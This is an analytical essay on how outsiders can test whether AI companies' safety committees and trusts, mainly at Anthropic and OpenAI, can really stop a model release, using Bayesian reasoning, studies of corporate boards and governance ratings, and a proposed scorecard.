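In a hypothetical group of 100 companies with safety committees, 60 keep no record of what their committees review. Twenty publish records showing that they obeyed their committees, and the other 20 withhold records showing that they ignored them. Outsiders see 80 companies that publish nothing, of which only a quarter are hiding something. If outsiders knew that every company kept records, they could safely conclude that all the companies that published nothing had something to hide.

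Decision records are a harder case than trust agreements because outsiders may not know whether the records exist. Outsiders knew that Anthropic had a trust agreement, but they don't know whether OpenAI's safety committee wrote anything down about a particular release.

A drafter can remove much of the ambiguity about missing documents by asking which documents exist before asking what they contain. The demand should therefore ask the company to confirm in writing any requested document that does not exist. Decision logs should also be numbered consecutively, so that if a company publishes only entries 14 and 16, readers know there is an entry 15.

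A company can still avoid creating awkward records, for example by taking the committee's advice over the phone. The demand should therefore include facts that must exist if the company's claim is true. If a committee reviewed a release, there must be a date when it did so, and a company's failure to supply that date casts doubt on its claim even if no one kept minutes. Honest companies, however, may have difficulty proving that a document does not exist. An auditor with access to the files could help by confirming that the company looked for it.

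### The likelihood test

The test for any disclosure is how much likelier it would be if the body had power than if it did not. Here, having power means that the company would obey the body when it objected to something managers wanted. Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief in light of evidence, puts the test in a convenient form:

odds after the disclosure = odds before it × P(disclosure | power) ÷ P(disclosure | no power)

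The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is P(disclosure | power), the probability of seeing the disclosure if the body has power, divided by the probability of seeing it if the body has none. A disclosure with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence that the body lacks power.

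Suppose 60% of companies with powerful committees would publish a binding rule that every release must wait for the committee's approval, but only 10% of companies with powerless committees would. A reader who gave a committee a 50% chance of being powerful should raise that to about 86% after seeing such a rule, because companies with powerful committees are six times as likely to publish one. If 95% of both groups would publish members' biographies, seeing the biographies should leave the reader's estimate at 50%.

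A disclosure is good evidence of a body's power only if a powerless body would be unlikely to produce the same thing. Asking only whether a powerful body would produce it is not enough, because biographies and almost everything else on a company's website easily pass that test.

Supporters and critics of a company can start with very different odds that its governance body has real authority and still agree on the likelihood ratio, which is how much a disclosure should change those odds. They can then debate how easily the company could have produced the disclosure even if the body lacked that authority, rather than whether they trust the company.

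### How often working boards object

Applying the test requires some idea of how a body with real power behaves, but researchers rarely get to read board minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained complete, uncensored minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and include 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings, and 2,459 decisions and updates.

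The boards voted wholly or partly against the chief executive in 2.5% of decisions. The rate was 4.5% for personnel and benefits and 1% for business issues. Boards asked for further information on 8% of items and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. At least one of these three things happened on 19.2% of items and in 63% of meetings.

The 3.3% disagreement rate in the working paper's abstract is a poor figure to quote, because the body of the paper gives 3.3% as the share of votes that were not unanimous. The abstract of the journal version (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) gives 2.5% for disagreement with the chief executive.

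Managers gave the boards a single option 99% of the time. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the replacement himself and told the board afterwards. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. An AI company could treat a model launch the same way, with the board approving a budget or contract but never voting on the launch itself.

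Some disagreements did not show in the vote. At two companies, the board thought the proposed annual budget was much too large. One board insisted on large cuts. At the other, the chief executive said he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his budget. Anyone who had not read the discussion would think the board had agreed with him.

These quiet boards did have power. Four of the 11 companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive that year, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that at least two of the four chief executives had left under pressure from the board. Outsiders could not have known this from public information. One of the two had stopped reporting worsening operational figures to his board, and some directors then made clear to him that he should go. The public announcement said he had accepted a new position and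 thanked him for his contribution.

Eleven companies from one small country are a narrow sample. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned only about $185 to $350 per meeting, and the researchers expected better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active. The difference in pay may matter less for Anthropic's trustees, who also have no financial stake in the company. More importantly, the Israeli boards dealt with everything from audits to company cars, whereas a safety committee sees mostly high-stakes questions and might object more often. The rates are a reasonable starting point for calculations, but they aren't a standard that an AI company's committee should meet.

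### What an empty record is worth

Suppose a committee has real power, objects to 2.5% of the decisions it reviews, and reviews 20 of them. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it never objects is 0.975 to the 20th power, or about 60%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates from the study. Its last column shows how many decisions a log would have to cover before the chance that such a committee never objected fell below 5%.

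| What the log records | Rate per item | Chance of an empty log after 20 items | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes against management on business issues | 1% | 82% | 299 |
| Votes against management on any issue | 2.5% | 60% | 119 |
| Requests for more information | 8% | 19% | 36 |
| Any vote against management, request or initiative | 19.2% | 1.4% | 15 |

If a powerless committee never objects, it leaves an empty veto record 100% of the time. The likelihood ratio for an empty record is then 60% divided by 100%, or 0.6. A reader who thought it 50% likely that the committee has real power should drop to 38%, a supporter at 80% to 71%, and a sceptic at 20% to 13%. None of them has reason to call the committee powerless on this evidence alone. A release is arguably a business issue, in which case the 1% rate applies and the reader at 50% should drop only to 45%.

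Logging milder interventions, such as requests for more information, makes an empty record much stronger evidence that a committee is powerless. If a working committee would request more information on 8% of items and a powerless one never would, a log of 20 items with no requests lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that the committee works from 50% to 16%.

However, powerless committees can ask questions too, and a company that wants its committee to look busy can encourage them. If a powerless committee asks on 4% of items, it leaves an empty log 44% of the time, and the same evidence lowers the reader's estimate only from 50% to 30%. The log should also give the subject of each request. One of the most active interventions in the Israeli study was a board's two-meeting inquiry into which employees should get company cars, and a safety committee could fill a log with questions of that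 kind.

Managers may also anticipate objections and drop plans before review. If they drop half of the plans that a powerful committee would have opposed, its objection rate falls from 2.5% to 1.25%, and the chance of no objections in 20 reviews rises from 60% to 78%. If managers feared the committee enough to drop every such plan, it would never record an objection, and its record would look the same as that of a committee with no power. Asking how many proposals managers withdrew or changed before review would help a little, but they could inflate that number by submitting plans they never meant to carry out.

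The independence assumption is also doubtful. The average Israeli meeting covered about six items. If interventions had fallen at random on 19.2% of items, roughly 73% of meetings would have had at least one, but only 63% did. Boards seem to have concentrated their interventions in certain meetings, though part of the gap may arise because some meetings covered very few items.

Differences between boards matter more. Boards requested information on 1% of items at the least inquisitive company and 21% at the most. If half of all working boards asked on 1% of items and half on 15%, the average would still be 8%, but 43% of logs would be empty after 20 items, compared with 19% if every board asked on 8%. A working board that rarely asks for information can therefore look powerless for years, so readers should be slow to condemn a board for an empty log alone.

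### Reforms that existed only on paper

Evidence from the US stock market suggests that companies can profit from announcing governance reforms they do not carry out. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied 408 large and medium-sized companies. Between 1985 and 1991, these companies adopted 197 long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie the chief executive's pay to performance over several years. In 102 cases, the company never granted the chief executive anything under the plan.

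Investors rewarded both groups. Over two days around the announcement, share prices rose about 2.1% more than expected at companies that never used their plans and 1.9% more at companies that did, a difference that was not statistically significant. About a year later, both groups still had gains of between 1.5% and 2%.

The explanation a company gave made more difference than whether it used the plan. Some companies wrote that the plan would align managers' interests with those of shareholders. Among companies that never used their plans, those that gave this explanation gained 2.8%, compared with 1.4% for those that didn't. For AI companies, the equivalent would be a well-written post about a trust's independence, which might win goodwill regardless of what the trust can do.

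Companies that used their plans announced the first grants in the same proxy statement as the plan, so careful investors could have noticed when a new plan came without grants, though they could not yet be sure that none would follow. Investors gave these companies the benefit of the doubt, whereas the unravelling argument predicts that they would have been suspicious. A demand about a newly announced power should therefore set a date for checking whether the company has put it into practice.

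The unused plans also seem to have displaced better reforms. Companies that adopted a plan, whether or not they used it, were less likely in later years to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair or to raise the proportion of outside directors. A trust without power could do similar damage if it made legislators or investors think someone was already watching the company.

Share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own stock, followed a similar pattern. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, found that companies were less likely to carry out announced buybacks when top executives had power over the board. A later study of more than 7,600 buyback programmes, described by the Illinois News Bureau, found that companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. Nothing obliged a company to complete a buyback, so even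 companies with no intention of buying could easily announce one. If the pattern carries over to AI companies, their claims about governance will be least reliable where executives dominate the governance body.

These studies show that large, closely watched companies have announced reforms without carrying them out, and that sophisticated investors rewarded them anyway. But the studies concern pay and buybacks rather than safety, and share prices measure what investors expect to earn, so the studies cannot show that any AI company's trust or committee is only for appearances.

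### Ranking the disclosures

The table lists the disclosures from weakest to strongest. A company could stage any of them, but the ones further down are more expensive to stage or require more people to cooperate.

| Disclosure | Why it ranks here | How a company could stage it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies and mission statements | Any company can publish them, whatever the body can do | Recruit eminent people who are too busy or too polite to object |
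| Meeting counts | A body that never meets cannot oversee much, but meetings are cheap | Hold short calls at which managers present slides |
| Full legal texts | An easy override would be visible to hostile lawyers | Put the override in a separate agreement, or grant strong powers to members who will not use them |
| Signed dissents | Members risk their standing with the company, and managers dislike publishing criticism | Encourage a harmless dissent on a minor matter |
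| Costly decisions against management | The company gave up money or time that its managers wanted to keep | Have managers pretend to want a release that was not ready |
| Outside confirmation | Someone whom the company does not control has checked the originals | Choose a friendly reviewer, narrow the question or withhold documents |

Biographies and meeting counts have some value, but more as warnings than as reassurance. Biographies can show that nobody on a safety committee understands AI, or that a supposedly independent member works for an investor. Meeting counts can show that a committee met only once in a year of serious incidents.

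Legal texts are also better evidence that a committee lacks power than that it has power. A clause that lets management dissolve the committee at will is nearly conclusive, but a strong clause doesn't show that the other conditions for power are met. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to fire the CEO in 2023, yet he returned within days. Legal texts are still harder to fake than meeting counts, because a company that publishes every related agreement can't strengthen a weak clause without giving up some control.

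A signed dissent is good evidence that the member was informed and felt free to speak. If the company went ahead anyway, the dissent is also evidence that the body could not stop the company. A company that publishes such a dissent deserves credit for candour, but candour is not evidence of restraint. The most persuasive dissents concern a major release and come from members who want to stay, since someone about to leave has less to lose.

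A costly decision counts as evidence of a governance body's authority only if outsiders can see evidence of what managers wanted beforehand. No company has provided this for the release delays of 2026. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays is better evidence, but not the strongest kind, because he chairs the committee whose power is in question and the lack of pushback he described may mean that managers did not much mind waiting.

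Outside confirmation is most valuable when it supports one of the other strong disclosures. An auditor who confirms that a trustee has a law degree adds very little. Suppose a company reports that its committee overruled management once in 20 reviews. A powerful committee that objects 2.5% of the time would do so at least once in 20 reviews about 40% of the time. If a company with a powerless committee would stage such an episode 20% of the time, the report is twice as likely to come from a company with a powerful committee, and a reader who began 50% confident that the committee is powerful should move to 67%. Now suppose an outside reviewer reads the drafts, interviews staff and would catch three out of four staged episodes. The chance of a successful fake falls to 5%, the ratio rises from 2 to 8, and the reader should move to 89%.

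The result of a review depends heavily on who conducts it. The law firm that examined Sam Altman's dismissal, for example, worked under two members of OpenAI's new board. Even an honest reviewer in that position may accept a narrow question. Unless the company discloses who chose the reviewer and on what terms, the reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence than an audit.

A reader with several disclosures can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the disclosures could not all be wrong for the same reason. If the same executive supplied the meeting count, the summary of advice and the account of a delayed release, one decision to mislead could make all three false, so together they deserve little more weight than the strongest of them alone. A former trustee's signed statement and emails that emerge in a lawsuit come from different people with different motives. If both describe the same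 objection, on the same date, with the same result, that agreement would have been very difficult for a company to arrange.

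## Scoring and comparing companies

Campaigners who collect answers from several companies will want to compare them, and journalists will ask for a single score. Rating firms have scored ordinary corporate governance for decades. Researchers have tested how well those ratings work, and their results suggest what an AI scorecard should avoid.

### How ISS rates listed companies

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises investment funds on how to vote at shareholder meetings. It also sells a rating called the Governance QualityScore. ISS-Corporate's *QualityScore Premium Tools* puts the rating's coverage at 5,600 companies in 30 markets, including the 3,000 largest in the United States. The rating could soon cover Anthropic, but not OpenAI while it remains unlisted.

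ISS starts with a list of questions about each company. Ising and Mueller (2021), in *ISS Issues Significant Update to Governance QualityScore*, counted more than 147 data points for US companies, covering four categories of board structure, pay, shareholder rights and takeover defences, and audit and risk oversight. ISS added 17 factors in 2021 and eight for US companies in 2024. ISS answers the questions only from what companies disclose and makes no estimates, according to ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore Methodology and Research Process* (2026).

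ISS then weights the answers, adds them up and ranks the company against others in its index or region. The company receives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 means it is among the 10% with the least governance risk. A reader who sees only this score cannot tell which answers or weights produced it. The score can also change when the company does nothing. If enough of its peers improve, a company's score might worsen from 3 to 5 with the same board and bylaws.

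ISS lets companies correct their data before it releases scores under a new method. In 2024 the correction period ran from 11 to 22 November, according to WilmerHale's *ISS Updates Governance QualityScore and Announces Data Verification Period* (2024), and ISS STOXX also keeps a free correction portal open all year. Anyone scoring AI companies should do the same. Companies have little reason to report mistakes that raise their scores, though, so the mistakes left uncorrected will tend to favor them. The scorer should therefore accept corrections from critics too, and publish all corrections.

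The business model is less admirable, because ISS-Corporate sells governance advice to the companies that ISS rates. This gives the group a financial interest in companies caring about their scores.

ISS's rating would also be a poor test of Anthropic's trust. ISS aligns the score with its voting policy in each region, and that policy exists mainly to protect shareholders. The founders' 50.1% of general votes would probably count against Anthropic, as would the exemption that lets Daniela Amodei sit on the nominating committee. But a trust meant to restrain a company for the public's benefit needs some protection from shareholders, so Anthropic could score badly partly because of features that make the trust stronger.

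ISS also gives voting advice, which has become less favorable to campaigners. It used to support many common environmental and social proposals by default, but for 2026 it switched to deciding case by case, according to Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025). The change covers proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political contributions. Paul, Weiss' *ISS Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* links it to continued regulatory pressure on proxy advisers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review how they regulate these firms. Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, has said that it will stop offering a standard set of voting recommendations in 2027. A proposal to publish a safety committee's charter falls outside the four topics, but its sponsor will probably still need reasons specific to the company.

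### Whether governance ratings predict anything

The best-known governance index comes from *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), in which Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied about 1,500 large US companies in the 1990s. They gave each company one point for each provision it had from a list of 24 that weakened shareholders' rights. An investor who bought the companies where shareholders had the strongest rights and bet against those where they had the weakest would have earned about 8.5% a year more than the investments' risk explained.

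In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell picked six of the 24 provisions as the ones that mattered: staggered boards, "poison pill" takeover defences, large payouts to executives after a takeover, limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, and supermajority requirements for mergers and for charter amendments. Companies with more of the six had lower market values and worse returns. The other 18 provisions showed no such link, so three-quarters of the original checklist had apparently added nothing. This is a good reason to distrust a scorecard that is promoted for its number of indicators.

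Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang reported in 2013 that the link with returns had disappeared in the years 2000 to 2008, perhaps because investors had learned to price governance into shares.

Part of the reported link between governance scores and stock returns may have come from errors in the data. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021), Jens Frankenreiter, Cathy Hwang, Yaron Nili and Eric Talley compared three decades of actual company charters with the standard datasets and found an error rate above 80% in the 24-provision index. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link.

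Even professional data can have mostly wrong totals when an index is long, because small error rates on each item add up. Suppose a coder gets each of 24 items wrong 7% of the time, and the errors are independent and do not cancel out. The chance that the total is right is 0.93 to the 24th power, or about 18%, so about 82% of totals would be wrong. With ten items, about 52% would be wrong. Legal texts are hard to code, so a scorecard needs a citation for every mark to let readers catch errors.

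Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker tested commercial governance ratings from ISS (then owned by RiskMetrics) and three competitors in *Rating the Ratings* (2010). They checked whether the ratings predicted which companies would later have to correct their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits or perform badly. The ratings mostly predicted these outcomes weakly or not at all, although one that relied heavily on accounting data did somewhat better. ISS's ratings also had little or no relation to its own voting recommendations.

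Raters also disagree with one another. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.54 for overall ratings and only 0.30 for governance, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. At 0.30, one rater's governance score explains about 9% of the variation in another's.

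"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorted ESG raters' 709 indicators into common categories to find the sources of their disagreement. Differences in how raters measured the same thing accounted for 56% of it, differences in what they chose to measure for 38%, and differences in weights for only 6%. Scorecard designers, who tend to argue about weights, would do better to spend that time defining exactly what earns each mark.

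None of this research concerns AI safety. It measures outcomes with thousands of examples, such as share prices and lawsuits. By contrast, perhaps half a dozen companies build the most capable AI models, and only OpenAI's board has publicly fought its chief executive and lost. Nobody can yet show that a governance score predicts whether a company will stop a dangerous release. Scorers could at least write down what they expect each company to do in its next dispute, based on its score, and check afterwards.

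### What current AI scorecards measure

The most prominent scorecard for AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades, though not every expert grades every domain.

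The governance domain has four indicators. One covers company structure, and the other three cover whether the whistleblowing policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. The table shows the results for the five US developers.

| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | What the index records about structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
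| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | The trust, its growing power over board seats, and shareholders' ability to change it |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | The Foundation's control, its equity, and the safety committee's place inside it |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | "For-profit company (part of Google)" |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | "For-profit company" |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | Its purchase by SpaceX, and the loss of its benefit-corporation status |

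OpenAI has a committee with written authority to halt a release, while Google DeepMind has no comparable body, yet their grades are one step apart. The governance grade is a poor measure of who can stop the chief executive. If an expert weighted the four indicators equally, company structure would make up a quarter of the governance grade and about 4% of the overall grade. But the experts choose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much structure counted.

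The structure indicator's definition refers to legally binding mechanisms that constrain managers and shareholders, which would include a governance body's power, but the evidence behind it mostly establishes that a body exists. The OpenAI entry describes the Foundation's $25 billion charitable commitment but not the committee's authority to halt a release. The Anthropic entry is better because it mentions the trustees' right to notice of major changes and their lack of a financial stake. Neither entry records whether the body has ever objected to a decision.

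The Anthropic entry was also out of date. It is labeled "Same as AI Safety Index Summer 2025" and describes a trust of five members. According to Anthropic's public announcements, the trust had three members on the day evidence collection closed, and one of its four board seats had been empty for twelve days.

The comments most relevant to governance bodies' power appear in a different domain, on companies' safety frameworks. The experts criticise OpenAI for letting its leaders override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over deployment. According to the index, it is also unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Someone comparing governance bodies should read those comments before the governance grades.

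The whistleblowing scores are the most detailed part of the governance domain, with 29 items that the institute marks from 0 to 10. Averaging these items can hide important gaps. Anthropic scores 8 for its reporting channels, which is the rounded average of eight items. One of those items is a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee. Anthropic scores 0 on that item, while OpenAI and Google score 10. An employee worried about the chief executive would care far more about that item than about the average.

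The second problem is a possible coding error. Google scores 10 on all four items under AI-specific protections, but the printed score for the group is 9. If the four item scores are right, Google's overall policy score rises from 5.6 to about 5.8, and Google overtakes Anthropic for first place. If one of them is a misprint, the ranking stays the same. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because the institute, to its credit, published the item scores.

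Some of the experts have also been involved in disputes with the companies they grade. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and Stuart Russell signed that year's open letter to OpenAI. People who know this subject well usually have opinions about it, and the institute's selection of experts is public. Publishing each expert's grades would let readers see whether those involved in disputes grade the companies differently.

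Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index takes a stricter approach, with 100 yes-or-no indicators that leave less room for differences of judgment. Its third edition, from December 2025, covered 13 companies, which averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. But most of the indicators concern how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it, so the index offers little help with governance bodies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes governance, accountability and enforcement as one of three layers in its framework for responsible AI. The framework organises a very broad field and does not distinguish a committee that can halt a release from one that can only advise.

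### A scorecard for the five conditions

A scorecard for governance bodies should start with one precise claim and test it at every company. The claim here is that the body could stop the company from releasing a model that its chief executive wants to release. A company could score badly on this claim but well on another, such as "The trust elects most of the board", or the reverse.

Each of the five conditions gets two marks, one for how much the company has disclosed and one for how well the disclosed facts support the claim.

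| Mark | Disclosed | Favourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No public document answers the question | The documents show that the condition fails |
| 0.5 | The public has a summary, an old version or part of the answer | The condition is partly met, with a serious gap |
| 1 | The current text or a dated record is public and complete | The documents show that the condition is met |

Marking disclosure and favourability separately stops a scorer from confusing secrecy with weakness. The Future of Life Institute gives 0 on its whistleblowing items when it finds no information, and admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. With separate marks, a company that publishes a terrible clause gets 1 for disclosure and 0 for favourability. If the documents do not settle the answer, the scorer gives a range for favourability, such as 0–1. Silence may still be a bad sign, but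 the scorer leaves that judgement to the reader.

Averaging the five marks would be a serious mistake because the claim fails if any one condition fails. For example, a body might get 0.1 for being informed in time and 1 for each of the other four conditions. Its members hardly ever hear about a release before it happens, so they can hardly ever stop one. The weakest mark, 0.1, describes their position much better than the average, 0.82, which makes the body look strong.

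The same logic holds if a reader treats the marks as probabilities. The chance that all five conditions hold cannot be greater than the chance that the least likely one holds, so the weakest mark is an upper limit on how much confidence the body deserves. The chance that all five hold can be much lower than that limit. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding and the five are independent, the combined chance is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, even though the average and the weakest mark are both 0.8.

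Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A trustee with good friends among the staff may learn things that no information right guarantees, and a determined committee may achieve a lot with a vague charter. When this happens, the scorer should raise the mark for the weaker condition and cite the evidence. Averaging the marks would automatically give the same credit to companies where it hadn't happened.

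When some marks are ranges, the scorer takes the lowest of the lower ends and the lowest of the upper ends. A body with four marks of 1 and one of 0–1 gets 0–1 overall, because its score depends on the missing document.

### Anthropic's marks

The marks below use public documents as they stood in late November 2026.

| Condition | Disclosed | Favourable | Document and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
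| The power is written down | 1 | 0.5 | Anthropic's filing, with the charter and trust agreement as exhibits. The trust elects and removes directors but cannot halt a release itself |
| Others cannot cancel it at will | 1 | 0.5 | The trust agreement, Exhibit 99.1. thezvi reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust |
| The body is informed in time | 0.5 | 0–1 | Morley and colleagues' 2023 account of the right to request information. The current terms may be weaker or stronger |
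| Its members are free and equipped to act | 0.5 | 0.5 | The filing, on trustees' lack of a financial stake, and Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment. No public budget, staff list or dated register of trustees |
| The power is used and obeyed | 0 | 0–1 | Anthropic's August 2026 post on its training pauses, which does not mention the trust. No public document records an objection |

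The second row needs the most care because its favourability mark is based on one commentator's reading of the amendment clause. A scorer should cite the clause itself before publishing a score.

Bernanke's appointment shows why the fourth condition gets only 0.5. He led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has rare experience of making urgent decisions under pressure from powerful companies. But his expertise is in economics, so the score should rise if Anthropic discloses that the trustees have technical staff.

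### OpenAI's marks

For OpenAI, the body is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

| Condition | Disclosed | Favourable | Document and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The power is written down | 0.5 | 1 | The memorandum with California's attorney general, which lets the committee halt even a model that meets OpenAI's thresholds. The committee's charter is not public |
| Others cannot cancel it at will | 0.5 | 0–1 | The same memorandum, which binds OpenAI to a regulator. Who can replace the committee's members depends on unpublished rules |
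| The body is informed in time | 0.5 | 0.5–1 | The memorandum's observation rights for Zico Kolter. No public text guarantees the committee a safety report before each release |
| Its members are free and equipped to act | 0.5 | 0.5 | The memorandum keeps Kolter off the commercial board, and Paul Christiano's statement on joining shows technical expertise. Other Foundation directors sit on both boards, and the committee's budget is not public |
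| The power is used and obeyed | 0.5 | 0.5 | Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for a delay and no pushback. No dates, and no public case of an order to halt |

Anthropic's disclosure marks average 0.6, compared with 0.5 for OpenAI, but OpenAI ranks higher if the companies are compared by their lowest marks, which are 0.5 for OpenAI and 0 for Anthropic. Anthropic had to publish its main legal documents to sell shares to the public, but nothing comparable has made it publish what its trustees do. OpenAI has given a partial answer for every condition, in one case only because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit.

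On favourability, both companies score 0–0.5 overall. The public documents rule out a full mark for either body, but leave open the possibility that one or both could not stop anything. They do not support ranking the companies, although an average would still rank them. Using the middle of each range, OpenAI would average 0.65 and Anthropic 0.5, which would make OpenAI's oversight look 30% stronger. Two-thirds of that gap comes from the stronger written power of OpenAI's committee, which cannot make up for a failure on another condition. The rest comes from using midpoints to guess how well informed each body is.

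Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should get "no claim" instead of a score, because none of them tells the public that a separate body can stop a release. This differs from a 0, which means the documents contradict a company's claim. If one of the three publicly claimed to have such a body, it would get a score like the other companies.

### Where a second scorer could disagree

A second person should score the companies without seeing the first set of scores. The table lists four changes to those scores that an informed scorer could reasonably make, and what would settle each one.

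| Mark | First scorer | Second scorer | Second scorer's reason | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, power written down, favourable | 0.5 | 1 | A majority of directors can stop a release, and the trust elects a majority | The charter's clause on the seventh seat, and an explicit rule on which releases go to the board |
| Anthropic, cannot cancel at will, favourable | 0.5 | 0 | The chief executive and president are two of the founders who could help to overrule the trust | The amendment clause in Exhibit 99.1 |
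| Anthropic, used and obeyed, disclosed | 0 | 0.5 | The trust's appointments to the board are public, and appointing directors is a use of its power | A rule on whether appointments count as use |
| OpenAI, used and obeyed, favourable | 0.5 | 0 | In November 2023 the company defied its nonprofit board within days | Dated records of decisions under the current committee |

The first disagreement is partly about the seventh seat on Anthropic's board. If Head Topics is right that the founders' committee must consent to that director, the trust can count on three of the seven seats, and the second scorer should return to 0.5. According to the same article, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. His opinion supports the lower score, but scorers should not substitute it for the clause.

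A better rule would resolve the third disagreement. The scorecard tests whether a body can stop a release, so an appointment seems too remote to count unless someone can show that it changed a decision. Both scorers are looking at the same facts but measuring them differently, which is a problem Berg and colleagues describe.

On the fourth, the first scorer has the better case, because the present committee has a narrower power than the 2023 board and is backed by an agreement with a regulator. But employees and investors could put the same pressure on the company today, so the documents cannot prove a scorer wrong for giving the older episode more weight.

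The two scorers agree on 16 of the 20 marks, or 80%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because both use 0.5 so often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. Here chance would produce 36% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

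That is respectable, but the four changes still alter the results a great deal. The second scorer gives both bodies an overall favourability of 0, while the first gives both 0–0.5. This is a weakness of using the lowest mark, because one mistaken 0 can give a company a much worse overall result than it deserves. The remedy is to publish all the marks from both scorers, with the clause or dated record behind each, and to check any 0 again before it becomes the headline result.

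The company should have ten working days before publication to correct factual errors, and should have to support each correction with a document. The scorers alone should decide the marks. They should date every mark, because a resignation or an amendment can quickly change a score, and revise the affected mark when they learn of the change instead of waiting for the next edition.
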